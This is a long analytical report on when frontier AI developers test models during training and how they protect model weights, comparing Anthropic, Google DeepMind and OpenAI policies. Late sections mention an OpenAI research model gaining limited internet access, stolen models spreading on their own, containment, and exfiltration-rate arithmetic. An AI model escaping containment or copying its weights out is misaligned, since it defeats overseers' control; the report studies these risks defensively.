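20 × ln 6 / ln 200 ≈ 6.8

points on that test. The new method added about 8. A better way of training the model that checks the answers was therefore enough to use up the whole buffer.

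These estimates are rough, and some are probably too high. Davidson and colleagues relied entirely on results from other papers, whose writers had a motive to choose tests on which their methods did well. In some comparisons, the larger model had too little training for its size, which made the enhancement look better than it was. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning when they used data from a newer set of models. Many gains are also limited to certain tasks. Toolformer, for example, didn't improve noticeably at translation, although it had a translation tool. The researchers also suspect that gains shrink when a developer combines several methods for the same task, so a developer shouldn't multiply the figures in the table together.

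Other gains can't be expressed as a multiple of effective compute. With scaffolding, a model can carry out tasks that a bare language model couldn't do at any size, however much extra pretraining it had. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues describe, a system built on GPT-4 planned chemical syntheses and carried them out through laboratory equipment.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training enhancements improve efficiency 3x each year, on top of the gains in pretraining. At that rate, the gain is about 1.3x in three months and 1.7x in six. Anthropic's worst-case margin of 1.5x would last a little over four months, and the full 6x buffer about 20 months.

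So the three-month limit in Anthropic's original rule was just short enough to keep up with this estimate, and a six-month limit would have been too long. But the limit helps only while the developer controls the model, because staff can then retest it every three months and strengthen its protection if the result changes. If someone steals the weights, the developer can do nothing about the methods that the thief adds later, even if the model was safely below the threshold when it was stolen. Anthropic acknowledged a version of this problem in 2023, when it wrote that a stolen ASL-3 model carried a small risk of surviving and spreading on its own after new developments in post-training.

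Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best enhancements available and treating the result as a lower bound. They add that a developer might need a smaller buffer if it monitors how customers use a model and blocks risky enhancements. A developer can do this for a model it serves itself, but not for stolen weights. The buffer should therefore be larger for deciding how to protect weights than for deciding whether to release a model.

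*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company policies, criticises one company's framework for giving too little detail about post-training gains. The framework allows the company to test more often or move its alert threshold if progress suggests that the buffer "is no longer adequate". The review adds that post-training gains grow more easily with reasoning models, which benefit from extra computation when they are used. A buffer based on 2023 methods would probably be too small for these models.

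### Whether 4x hides too much

The size of the interval was questioned from the start. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the company's responsible scaling policy (RSP), defended such policies in the blog post *RSPs are pauses done right*. A reader asked why Anthropic had picked 4x. The reader accepted that proper testing takes a lot of work, but thought that such a wide interval "could hide a lot" once models were very large. For example, the reader would be very keen to know what a model in training with three times the computation of GPT-4 could do.

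The buffer is a partial answer. If the last test did not trigger, the model was more than 6x below the threshold in effective compute, so after a 3x increase it would still be more than 2x below. A test at 3x would give the public and the company useful information, but under the rule's assumptions, skipping it would not expose dangerous weights.

The disagreement is mainly about those assumptions. Replying to a related worry, Hubinger wrote that testing during training should work as long as there was "some continuity in capabilities", and that an extremely abrupt jump was unlikely. Dangerous abilities tend to rise together, so any one of several tests might give the warning. Hubinger conceded that, for the same reason, the dangers might all arrive at once.

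Baherwani and colleagues found sudden jumps in small models, which are less reassuring than Hubinger's reply. If a model lacks only one skill it needs to be dangerous, a buffer measured in effective compute gives no reliable warning before the model gains that skill.

Another reader objected that Anthropic's definition of danger covered only known methods and a 1 per cent budget, which the reader thought far from conservative if someone might steal the model. The reader suggested forecasting what more effort, or several more years of progress, could add. The gains measured since then support the objection, as does DeepSeek's work on R1, which went well over that budget.

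Practical experience supports the reply that frequent testing takes too much time. If a full round of tests takes about a month, testing every three months takes up a third of the year. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a blog post on the 2024 version of the policy, quotes the company as saying it moved to six months because the three-month schedule had forced staff to prioritize frequent tests over more thorough ones and over work on better methods. Running a strong test twice a year may well catch more than running a weak one four times.

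Smaller multiples have the same problem. For a model with 100 times the effective compute of the last one tested, a 6x rule requires two tests along the way, a 4x rule requires three, and a 2x rule requires six. Early in the run, some of these tests would be due only a day or two apart, and staff would have to start a month-long evaluation before finishing the previous one.

Testing more often was not worth much in Anthropic's early years because the tests were not thorough enough. In a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of the company's stress-testing team wrote that there had been significant under-elicitation, but thought the risk of having crossed a threshold was still low because the models were so far from it. A company whose models are near a threshold, as Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 might be in biology, can't rely on that distance to make up for weak tests.

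### Smaller multiples, calendar limits and cheap checks

Anthropic suggested that more dangerous models might call for tests at every 2x increase in effective compute, or for a larger buffer. A 2x interval with a 6x buffer leaves a 3x margin in the worst case, and so does a 4x interval with a 12x buffer. The smaller interval requires twice as many tests. The larger buffer requires no extra tests, but the warnings trigger at half the effective compute, so the company has to strengthen its security or pause earlier. If effective compute grows 10x a year, a warning 12x below the threshold comes about 13 months ahead, compared with nine months for 6x. A company that needs a year to build better protection would be better off with the larger buffer.

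Calendar limits work best late in a run, when fixed multiples are weakest. With a test every seven days after day 40, effective compute grows by less than 1.2x between tests, and the steps get smaller as the run continues. Calendar limits work badly early in a run, because a month that begins on day 10 covers a fourfold increase, and the increase could be larger if the developer adds chips. Testing at whichever limit comes first, as Anthropic's rule did, avoids the main weakness of each.

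Hubinger also suggested limiting the size of the next model relative to the last one that tests had shown to be safe. If a finished model did not trigger a warning set 6x below the threshold, a developer could train a new one with up to 4x the effective compute and still be 1.5x below the threshold, even if every test during the run failed. This limit depends much less on fast testing. But at 10x growth a year, 4x is only about seven months of progress, so a company that wanted to move faster would have to stop and test an intermediate model.

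Automatic checks take fewer resources than full evaluations, so they can run far more often. In August 2023, a month before Anthropic's policy, *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests* (Hillebrandt, 2023) proposed testing more frequently as a run used more computation. Developers would check the loss automatically and add tests of real and dangerous abilities. They would first try a new training method with much less computation than the leading model had used, then pause to measure the improvement. Training would stop automatically if the checks showed a sudden jump or suggested that the model would end up far beyond existing ones. Testing at fixed multiples instead spreads the tests further apart in time as the model gets closer to its final ability.

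Frequent checks would greatly improve the worst case if they worked. With a check at every 1.2x increase in effective compute, a 6x buffer would still leave a factor of 5, and a warning on day 40 would come 160 days before the threshold. A run that grows 16-fold would need about 15 checks, which is practical for automatic tests but impossible for trials with people.

The checks are weak because they track something easier to measure than danger. Hillebrandt points out that loss improves early while useful abilities lag behind, so unremarkable scores can hide progress that shows up later. Anthropic's own rule allowed a similar shortcut. Staff could give a model a simple multiple-choice test and skip the thorough one unless the score was high. This saves weeks of work if the simple test is easier to pass than the real task, as a knowledge quiz may be for biology. It is much less safe for skills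 that depend on fine-tuning and tools, because a half-trained model will not show those skills on a quiz. An alarming score on a simple check is therefore a good reason to run the full evaluation sooner, but developers have little reason to delay it because of a reassuring score.

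## When company policies require tests, from 2023 to 2026

In their first policies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all required tests when effective compute grew by a set multiple, so a test could be due during a training run. Google DeepMind dropped this rule in February 2025, OpenAI in April 2025 and Anthropic in February 2026. Most tests are now due when a company wants to release a model or use it widely among its own staff, and by then the weights have existed for weeks or months.

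| Policy | What starts a full round of tests or a risk analysis | Does it cover a model still in pretraining? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4x effective compute, or three months | Yes |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4x effective compute, or six months | Yes |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Release of a significantly more capable model, or a notable model in internal use; also a general report every three to six months | No |
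| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6x effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress (as an aim) | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Regular tests, with no fixed interval | Where the company thinks it appropriate |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | First release outside the company, and later versions with material gains | Not by requirement |
| OpenAI, December 2023 (draft) | 2x effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | Yes |
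| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release, or a significant agent that only staff use | Only if forecasts justify it |

### Anthropic's move to periodic reports

Anthropic kept the 4x figure when it rewrote its policy in October 2024, but used it to decide whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. A model also met that standard after six months of progress in fine-tuning and other elicitation. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, could order a full assessment at any time. Otherwise, Anthropic required no further testing.

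Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, so a model could still reach the 4x mark in the middle of a run. Training could continue during the assessment. If a run passed the mark on day 25 and the assessment took the month that Anthropic allowed, the decision would come on day 55. At a constant rate of training, the model would by then have 2.2 times the effective compute of the version that staff had tested.

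The same rewrite removed the 6x safety buffer. Anthropic said testing methods go out of date as research advances, and nobody could yet predict with confidence how large the buffer should be. Staff instead had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold unless widely available post-training methods improved surprisingly fast. They also had to leave a margin in case someone stole the model in the months after the tests and improved it, though the company conceded that this was very difficult to estimate.

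Safety then depended on how far below a threshold staff thought a model had to be. If they cleared a model that was only 2x below the threshold, it could be 2x past it by the time the next test was due. When a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer was allowed but not required to limit further training to less than 4x until stronger protection was ready.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It had already promised to report on the sabotage risk from every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

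Two weeks later, reports became the centre of the policy. Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The reports cover all released models, along with internal models that could pose much greater risks from misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals nobody intended) or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses much greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The 30 days start from the finding, not from the day staff began using the model.

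The rule for internal models leaves out biology. If staff were using a model that was much better at helping to design a biological weapon, but no more worrying in other ways, Anthropic would not have to analyse that risk publicly until it released the model. This is reasonable if the concern is misuse by customers, who can't use an internal model, but much less so if the concern is theft.

These rules do not cover a model in pretraining, which nobody is using yet. The 2026 policy has no equivalent of the 2025 rule that required a pause if a new model matched one still waiting for ASL-3 security. Anthropic now promises to delay development in only one case, when it has, or is about to have, a model that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic could argue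 strongly that catastrophic risk was contained. Since April 2026 the policy has also stated explicitly that the company may pause whenever it thinks fit.

### Google DeepMind drops the 6x aim

In version 2.0 of its framework, dated 4 February 2025, Google DeepMind replaced its 6x aim with a plan to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that showed signs of an exceptional jump in ability. Where appropriate, it would also assess the likelihood of dangerous abilities before and during training. Footnotes explain other changes, such as the removal of a risk category for autonomous models, but the passage on testing does not explain this one. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) presented the new version as an improvement in security.

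Google DeepMind kept a safety buffer but no longer gave its size. It sets an "alert threshold" for each dangerous ability, to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next round of tests. Staff know how much growth the warning has to cover when tests run at every 6x increase in effective compute, but if the next round depends on the next release, they have to guess how far training will have gone by then.

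Version 3.0, from September 2025, linked the full assessment to a model's first release outside the company. Later versions of the model needed another assessment only if they had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. To find out, Google DeepMind ran general capability tests, which it might do at the end of a pretraining or post-training run. In version 3.1, published in April 2026, the company commits more firmly to such checks but mentions running them only at the end of post-training. The checks take into account a model's origin, its size and its scores on general benchmarks, and staff may add automated versions of the warning tests. The company may skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its governance body accepts the remaining risk.

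Once a model reaches a threshold for misuse, Google DeepMind requires adequate security for its weights before further development or release. But the full assessment that would show the model has reached the threshold is due only before the first release. A model could therefore cross the threshold during pretraining and go through months of further work before the company had to find out that the security requirement applied.

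The rules for staff use have a similar gap. Google DeepMind requires a review before "high-risk" internal use, but only for models it has already found to reach a certain level in automating AI research or evading human oversight. The company also says it manages risk "as appropriate" on various checkpoints throughout development, so its staff can test much earlier than required.

### OpenAI tests what it deploys

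OpenAI's 2023 draft set a 2x interval for tests and called for the testing team to report to the company's leaders and board every month. OpenAI also planned independent audits of the results.

In April 2025, version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* replaced this schedule with a list of deployments that need testing. OpenAI tests every leading model it plans to release. It also tests any agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself) that substantially advances what AI can do, even if only staff will use it. An existing model needs new tests if the company significantly changes its conditions of use, for example by publishing its weights. A minor update also needs tests if it turns out to be unexpectedly capable. During development, OpenAI puts a checkpoint through the same process only if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

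OpenAI explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that, with reasoning models, it could now improve its models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". It therefore wanted automated tests that it could run on every covered model, and reserved slower work, such as laboratory studies and attacks by human experts, for when its internal safety advisers asked for it.

This is a good argument against the 2x rule, since a measure of pretraining compute would have missed most of the gains from reinforcement learning. It is a weaker argument for waiting until deployment to test, because a reinforcement learning run also produces checkpoints, and OpenAI could have scheduled its new automated tests at regular points in the run. Those tests are cheaper and faster than the older ones, so they are better suited to frequent checks during training.

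The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues, while discussing risks that the framework leaves out, that a company has to track and test for risks long before they become problems. It warns that OpenAI may put off dealing with abilities that are not yet dangerous enough until it is too late. OpenAI partly addresses this by starting work on safeguards before any formal finding if a model appears likely to cross a threshold, but this helps only if someone has noticed that the model is getting close.

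OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited staff use of a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. Treating staff use as a kind of deployment gave the company a chance to find these problems before customers did. But the weights had existed the whole time, and the earlier tests had made the model look better than it was.

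In August 2026 OpenAI went further, according to a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had done smaller training runs and evaluations. Results from the smaller runs arrive before the larger model's weights exist and could be stolen. This was a one-off decision, though, and a smaller run may not show everything that the larger one will learn. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* put the extra computing for safety during development at 20 per cent.

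### Other developers and the law

A few other companies' policies also have rules based on compute or stage of development. Naver, a South Korean internet company included in METR's (2025) comparison of policies, adopted a testing schedule in 2024 similar to Google DeepMind's original one. It aimed to test its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had grown sixfold.

Compute also matters in law, but mainly for deciding which models the rules cover. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with such laws, and notes that this framework depends on legal compute thresholds while the *Preparedness Framework* does not. The European Union's threshold, for example, does not determine when a developer should retest a model. OpenAI decides that based on elapsed time and changes to the model. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework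 for enterprises*, the company reconsiders its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It has to revise a report if post-training changes what the model can do, or if connecting the model to new systems makes it riskier.

The EU's code of practice comes closer to the original company policies. It calls for developers to run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points that they choose and justify themselves, based for example on time, training compute or stage of development. A developer could meet this by testing at every 4x increase or at the end of each post-training run. The code therefore makes testing during development a normal expectation but doesn't set how much a model may grow between tests.

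### Missed deadlines and a missing buffer

In October 2024 Anthropic published a review of its first year under its policy. It admitted four lapses:

- Staff finished the latest round of tests three days after the three-month limit.
- They had replaced the sample autonomy tasks in the policy with new ones without updating the policy, which was ambiguous about whether they had to.
- Some tests lacked basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or make several attempts at an answer.
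- In one subject, nobody had designed the tests to trigger 6x below the threshold.

The missed deadline mattered least, though it has probably had the most attention. Anthropic explained that staff used the three extra days to improve their elicitation, and three days add very little to a three-month interval. Anthropic responded by doubling the interval to six months.

The gaps in elicitation were potentially much more serious. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the gain from either method could exceed the whole 6x buffer, though their figures come from older models and don't apply directly to biology or hacking. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models, and in 2024 they were probably far enough from the thresholds for this to be true.

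The rule depended on early warnings, so the missing buffer undermined it. Instead of a designed buffer, the company relied on its observations and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, and noted that it might need quantitative predictions later. It dropped the requirement when it rewrote the policy that month.

Outsiders could learn about these lapses because Anthropic had set specific numerical requirements and then checked its work against them. A test cannot be found three days late if it is only due "regularly", nor can an analysis if its deadline starts only when the company decides that a model is notable. About once a year, Anthropic now commissions an outside review of whether it has followed its main procedures, but the reviewers do not judge whether its conclusions about risk are right. Google DeepMind checks its own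 adherence at least once a year and sends the result to its internal governance bodies. OpenAI planned independent audits in 2023, but the 2025 version of its policy instead promises to use outside testers when the company thinks a model warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available.

### Arguments over the changes

Anthropic gave the fullest reasons for abandoning fixed thresholds and tests. When it announced the February 2026 version of its policy, it said the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

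This is strong evidence that a developer cannot always settle the question by testing at the right moment. A 2x interval would have produced more quick tests, which the models already passed, but it would not have made the laboratory trials faster. Testing during training is still useful, because a quick test that a model fails badly is informative, and a model that suddenly starts to pass one deserves a closer look at once.

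Anthropic's other main reason was competition. It argued that it could not keep risks low by itself, and that if careful companies paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. It also pointed to slow progress on regulation and to RAND's view that the highest level of weight security (SL5) would probably need government help. These are reasons not to promise a pause or SL5 security, but they have much less to do with when to run tests, since testing a checkpoint doesn't slow a company down much.

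At first, GovAI took a rather negative view of the new policy. Its researchers feared that Anthropic would be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because publishing a report that admits a high risk attracts less attention than breaking a promise to pause. They also worried that other companies would loosen their policies without publishing similar reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public version of its reports. Outside review is required only in narrow cases, chiefly when a report covers an extremely capable model and omits important information.

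GovAI's analysts became more positive about the policy after studying it closely. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and an escape clause in earlier versions would have let it lower its protections if competitors had weaker ones. They also accepted Anthropic's argument that a company has a reason not to declare that a model has passed a threshold if doing so brings very expensive safeguards or a pause. Those consequences also give a developer a reason to test less rigorously. The analysts especially welcomed the reports on internal models, which no other leading company published in a structured way. The reports are less useful on theft, though, because the rule on internal models omits biology.

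In January 2025, METR argued that tests before release miss earlier risks such as theft. At the time, the published policies of all three companies still included a multiple of effective compute as a trigger for tests. Within 14 months, all three had moved their main requirements closer to release. OpenAI and Anthropic also added internal use to their triggers, which addresses part of METR's concern.

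### One training run under the old and new rules

This example uses the same 100-day pretraining run, which ends with 16 times the effective compute of the last model tested, and adds 30 days of post-training. Staff start using the model on day 130, and the company releases it on day 160. The table compares when each company's original and current rules would first impose a requirement.

| Company | Tests due under the original rule | First test, review or analysis due under the current rule |
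|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Days 25 and 100 | By day 160 |
| Google DeepMind | Day 38 | Before release on day 160 |
| OpenAI | Days 13, 25, 50 and 100 | Before staff use on day 130 if the model is a significant agent, otherwise before release on day 160 |

Anthropic's date is the same whether staff use or release triggers the analysis. If Anthropic decided on day 130 that the internal model posed much greater risks, its 30 days would end on day 160. If the model were an update of an earlier one, Google DeepMind would also run a quick check when post-training ended on day 130.

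Under any of the current policies, the finished base model, saved on day 100, would normally go at least 30 days without a required test. It could go 60 days under Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies, and under OpenAI's if it were not a significant agent. Two kinds of rule could require a test before day 130. OpenAI has to select a checkpoint if it forecasts a severe risk during development, and a company that follows the EU's code has to test at the points it has chosen for itself. The companies may well test sooner by choice, as Anthropic did when it used an earlier snapshot of Mythos 5 for its slower trials.

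## Protecting weights without waiting for a test result

Under the companies' current policies, a finished base model can exist for a month or two before anyone has to test it. A developer can avoid depending on the test by setting the level of protection before training begins, based on what the model might be able to do, and relaxing it later if the results allow. This means choosing protections for a model that does not exist yet. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls this an "evidence dilemma", because developers have to prepare for severe harms before they have clear evidence of the abilities that could cause them.

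Before test results are available, a developer can set the security level for a model's weights by forecasting the model's abilities, by treating the model as dangerous unless staff can show that it is safe, or by applying the same high standard to every frontier training run.

### A forecast made before training

Forecasting starts from the last model that staff tested thoroughly. Let d be that model's distance below the capability threshold, as a multiple of effective compute. Let m be the planned growth in effective compute, g the expected gain from post-training, and u an allowance for error. The new model needs stronger protection from its first day if

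m × g × u ≥ d

Suppose a developer plans to use three times as many operations as before, with methods that are twice as good, so m is 6. Anthropic's informal estimate of post-training gains, 3x a year, gives a g of about 1.7 over six months. Multiplying m by g gives a little over 10x. If the last model was 10x below the threshold, the next one would probably reach it, though a forecast based on pretraining alone would have put it safely below.

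With an allowance of 2x, the developer would strengthen protection for any run that follows a model less than about 21x below the threshold. If pretraining gains 10x a year and post-training 3x, effective compute grows 30x a year, so the allowance brings the extra protection forward by only about two and a half months.

The least reliable part of the calculation is d, because nobody can measure the distance to a threshold that no model has reached. Staff have to estimate it from how close the last model came to passing its tests. If they think that model was 40x below the threshold when it was 10x below, the allowance will not cover the error.

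Shah and colleagues recommend preparing safeguards on a timescale set by forecasts of when a model will reach a threshold. They rely on what they call approximate continuity, meaning that general ability does not jump while computation and research effort grow gradually. Progress could still be fast in calendar time. If AI speeds up AI research, developers may have very little time to react, so they favour safeguards that a developer can put in place quickly. Weights are difficult to protect quickly because the hardest parts of security take years to build. Developers therefore have to forecast much further ahead for security than for, say, a filter on customers' requests. A model could also suddenly gain one dangerous skill even if its general ability grows gradually.

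A company can tie its security work to a milestone that it expects to come before the threshold. Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic aimed to have met its ASL-3 security standard, or be close to meeting it, by the time a model could do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours by itself. Staff can test for such a milestone, which makes it firmer than an estimate of d. But meeting the standard by then was only an aim, and a model's skill at software is a poor guide to its knowledge of biology.

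Developers also differ on how much to decide in advance. In 2025 Anthropic promised to specify the safeguards for each threshold before it trained or released a model that reached it. Google DeepMind states in its 2026 framework that it may decide on specific measures only when a model reaches a threshold, based on the threats at that time. This lets the company respond to new kinds of attack, but any measure that requires different buildings or hardware will come too late.

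### Counting an unclear result as a dangerous one

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic treated a model as over a threshold if staff could not show that it was far enough below. The company would then move the model to the ASL-3 standard while running a second assessment to confirm that it did not need ASL-4. Anthropic could "deploy or store" a model only if it was far enough below the thresholds or the stronger safeguards were in place, so the rule also covered models it had not deployed. If the company could not put the safeguards in place immediately, it had to reduce the risk in other ways until it could.

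Anthropic first used the rule for Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet that February, it had forecast a substantial probability that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain, and then use, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

In one trial, Anthropic asked people to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and graders scored the plans. People with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average. People who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63 per cent, about 2.5 times as much. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 raised scores by a factor of about 1.7. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 had passed the threshold, as it had done for every earlier model. It did not conclude that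 Opus 4 had passed it.

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standards and Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. It reported that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 protection. The company described its use of ASL-3 for Opus 4 as precautionary and provisional, and said it might return the model to ASL-2 if later work showed that it was below the ASL-3 threshold.

The move included more than 100 security controls. Two people had to authorise access to the weights, and staff computers could run only approved software. Anthropic also introduced an early form of limits on outbound traffic. Because the weights are so large, a system that watches for unusual amounts of data leaving the network has a good chance of noticing and blocking an attempt to steal them.

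Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had loosened the standard shortly before meeting it. A policy update on 14 May had narrowed the security requirement so that it no longer covered theft by employees who already had access to systems that process the weights. The objection is serious because a rule that counts unclear results as dangerous protects weights only as well as the standard it activates, and the company writes the standard it has to meet.

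The rule also left the timing gap open. The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 14 May, eight days before the release, still placed all of the company's models under ASL-2, a standard meant to stop most opportunistic attackers. The weights of Opus 4 almost certainly existed by then. Anthropic may have guarded them better than its policy required, but it didn't formally raise the standard until the release. A rule of this kind determines how to interpret an unclear result, but the company still has to wait for that result.

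A developer could close the gap by treating "no result yet" like "unclear result". Every checkpoint would get stronger protection from the start of the run until tests showed that the model did not need it. This would have suited Opus 4 well, since Anthropic had given three months' notice of the likely outcome. A weak test could still wrongly clear a model and end the stronger protection.

### One high standard for every leading run

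Holding every leading training run to the same high security standard removes the need to forecast each model's abilities. METR comes close to this position. It notes that researchers who study dangerous pathogens and developers of nuclear technology must take strong security measures long before anyone uses the results. It wants the same for developers of AI that could automate AI research or help build advanced biological weapons, and it wants developers to avoid building models their safeguards can't handle. The case for early security is in one respect even stronger for AI than METR's comparison suggests, because a laboratory usually knows which pathogen it is working on, while an AI developer doesn't know what a model can do until testing is over.

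Someone still has to decide which training runs count as leading ones. A limit on the number of operations can be applied before training starts, but it misses gains from better methods. A better cut-off would be the effective compute of the last model that completed a full set of tests without reaching a capability threshold. Runs below that level could use ordinary protection, and runs above it would get the high standard. The rule would also have to cover reinforcement learning on an existing base model. Otherwise, a company could gain 18 months of progress from the same base model, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-4o's successors, without having to meet the high standard.

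Choosing which security level to require is harder. The leading companies could reach RAND's SL3, but it would not keep out a state, while requiring SL5 now would stop them from training at all. SL4 depends on hardware that companies have to plan for well ahead. A fixed standard would probably have to start at SL3 and rise on a published schedule. Setting that schedule would require a forecast of AI progress, though a much less detailed one than a forecast for each model.

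The table compares the three approaches using the earlier example, in which pretraining ends on day 100, post-training on day 130 and testing on day 160. It assumes the developer has the stronger measures ready to switch on.

| How the developer sets the level | When stronger protection starts | What happens if the developer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast before training | Day 0, if the forecast is high enough | If the forecast is too low, the weights have only ordinary protection until the result on day 160 |
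| Unclear result counts as dangerous | Day 160 | If the tests wrongly clear the model, stronger protection never starts |
| High standard for every leading run | Day 0 | If the model is harmless, the developer has paid for protection it did not need |

When the risk is theft, the serious mistakes are in the first two rows. The mistake in the last row wastes money and time, but the developer can correct it after the tests.

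### Protecting a run while it is under way

Weights are hard to protect during a training run because thousands of chips use them constantly, the run saves new copies every few minutes, and engineers have to be able to step in when something breaks.

The usual first step is to reduce the number of people who can access the weights on their own. Shah and colleagues propose doing this with interfaces, which are programs that let people do ordinary development work on the weights without receiving a copy. A researcher could, for example, start a fine-tuning job or request a test score through the interface. The security team can then focus on securing the interface instead of every researcher's computer. For a live run, the interface also has to cover repairs, because an engineer restarting a failed job at night is the person most tempted to bypass the rules.

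Checkpoint storage can be stricter than storage for finished models because few things need to read from it. The training job writes to it constantly but reads from it only to recover from a failure, and testers need a copy now and then. The store can therefore accept new checkpoints from the training job and refuse almost every request to read them. If testers work on machines inside the same protected zone, they do not need to move their copy out. Deleting old checkpoints on a fixed schedule leaves fewer copies to guard.

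Isolating development from production means keeping models in training on separate networks from the models customers use, with separate passwords and keys. A production model has to accept requests from strangers and often runs in many data centres. A training cluster needs to do neither, so a developer can close many routes into it that must stay open in production. Isolation also stops an intruder who breaks into a production system from moving on to a newer and more capable model.

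Encryption easily protects stored checkpoints, since a copied file is useless without its key. But chips normally have to decrypt the weights to use them, which leaves the weights exposed. Confidential computing avoids this exposure, though RAND judged it unready in 2024. In a training run, the links between chips also have to carry encrypted data, which adds work to connections that are often already the slowest part of the system.

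Limits on outbound traffic gain the most from this separation. Stored at two bytes each, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 0.8 terabytes. The time that someone needs to send them out is

time = size of the weights / permitted rate

Copying a model's weights, if they take up about 810 gigabytes, takes under two hours at one gigabit a second, the speed of a good home connection. At ten megabits a second it takes seven and a half days, which gives a security team time to notice. A thief could cut the file to a quarter of its size by storing each weight less precisely, so any limit on outbound transfer speed has to be set for a smaller file than the developer's own.

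Such a limit is much easier to apply to a training cluster than to a customer service. A service that produces a million tokens a second sends out roughly four megabytes of text every second, which adds up to the size of the weights in under two and a half days. The developer cannot lower the limit much without turning customers away, so it has to check what the traffic contains. A training cluster needs to send out little more than logs and scores, so its limit can be far lower.

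Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* groups measures of these kinds into levels. Level 3 may include measures that prevent any one person from accessing weights alone, harden the infrastructure and keep data from leaving. Level 4 adds isolation of the weights and stronger data centre security. The company follows the aims of RAND's levels rather than RAND's specific measures, which gives it room to adapt but makes its level 3 hard for outsiders to compare with those of other companies. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* lists access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outbound traffic, monitoring and programmes to detect threats from staff.

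OpenAI has since cut its training runs off from the live internet, for a different reason. In September 2026, the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of its research models gained limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October with extra safeguards, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reported that the models now work with a stored copy of the web.

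OpenAI built this environment to contain its models, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, gives containment as the aim for the research stage. The environment closes one route that a thief might also use, but it does nothing about an employee with access to the checkpoint store or an intruder who enters through the company's staff systems. Shah and colleagues suggest treating the model as an untrusted insider. A developer that did this thoroughly would also get some protection from human insiders, because access controls and monitoring apply to both. It is less certain that controls on people would also contain a model, since a control designed to stop people copying files may not stop a model that has a legitimate reason to use them.

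### How strong protection is at present

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of the two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, writes that two people familiar with the matter said both were at or just below level 3 of RAND's five security levels. Both can therefore probably keep out criminal groups, but not skilled hackers working for a government.

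Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic disputed the report's description of the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters, which could not verify the report.

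Anthropic's objection matters, since an outsider who cannot see a company's systems may miss both strengths and weaknesses. The rating also rests on two unnamed people, and the many news stories that followed are based on the same report. But Faisal reports that Anthropic itself, in an August 2026 risk report, described its security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 as not good enough. It treated sophisticated insiders, and state hackers who use newly discovered flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no leading developer meets that standard and that it was investing heavily to meet it.

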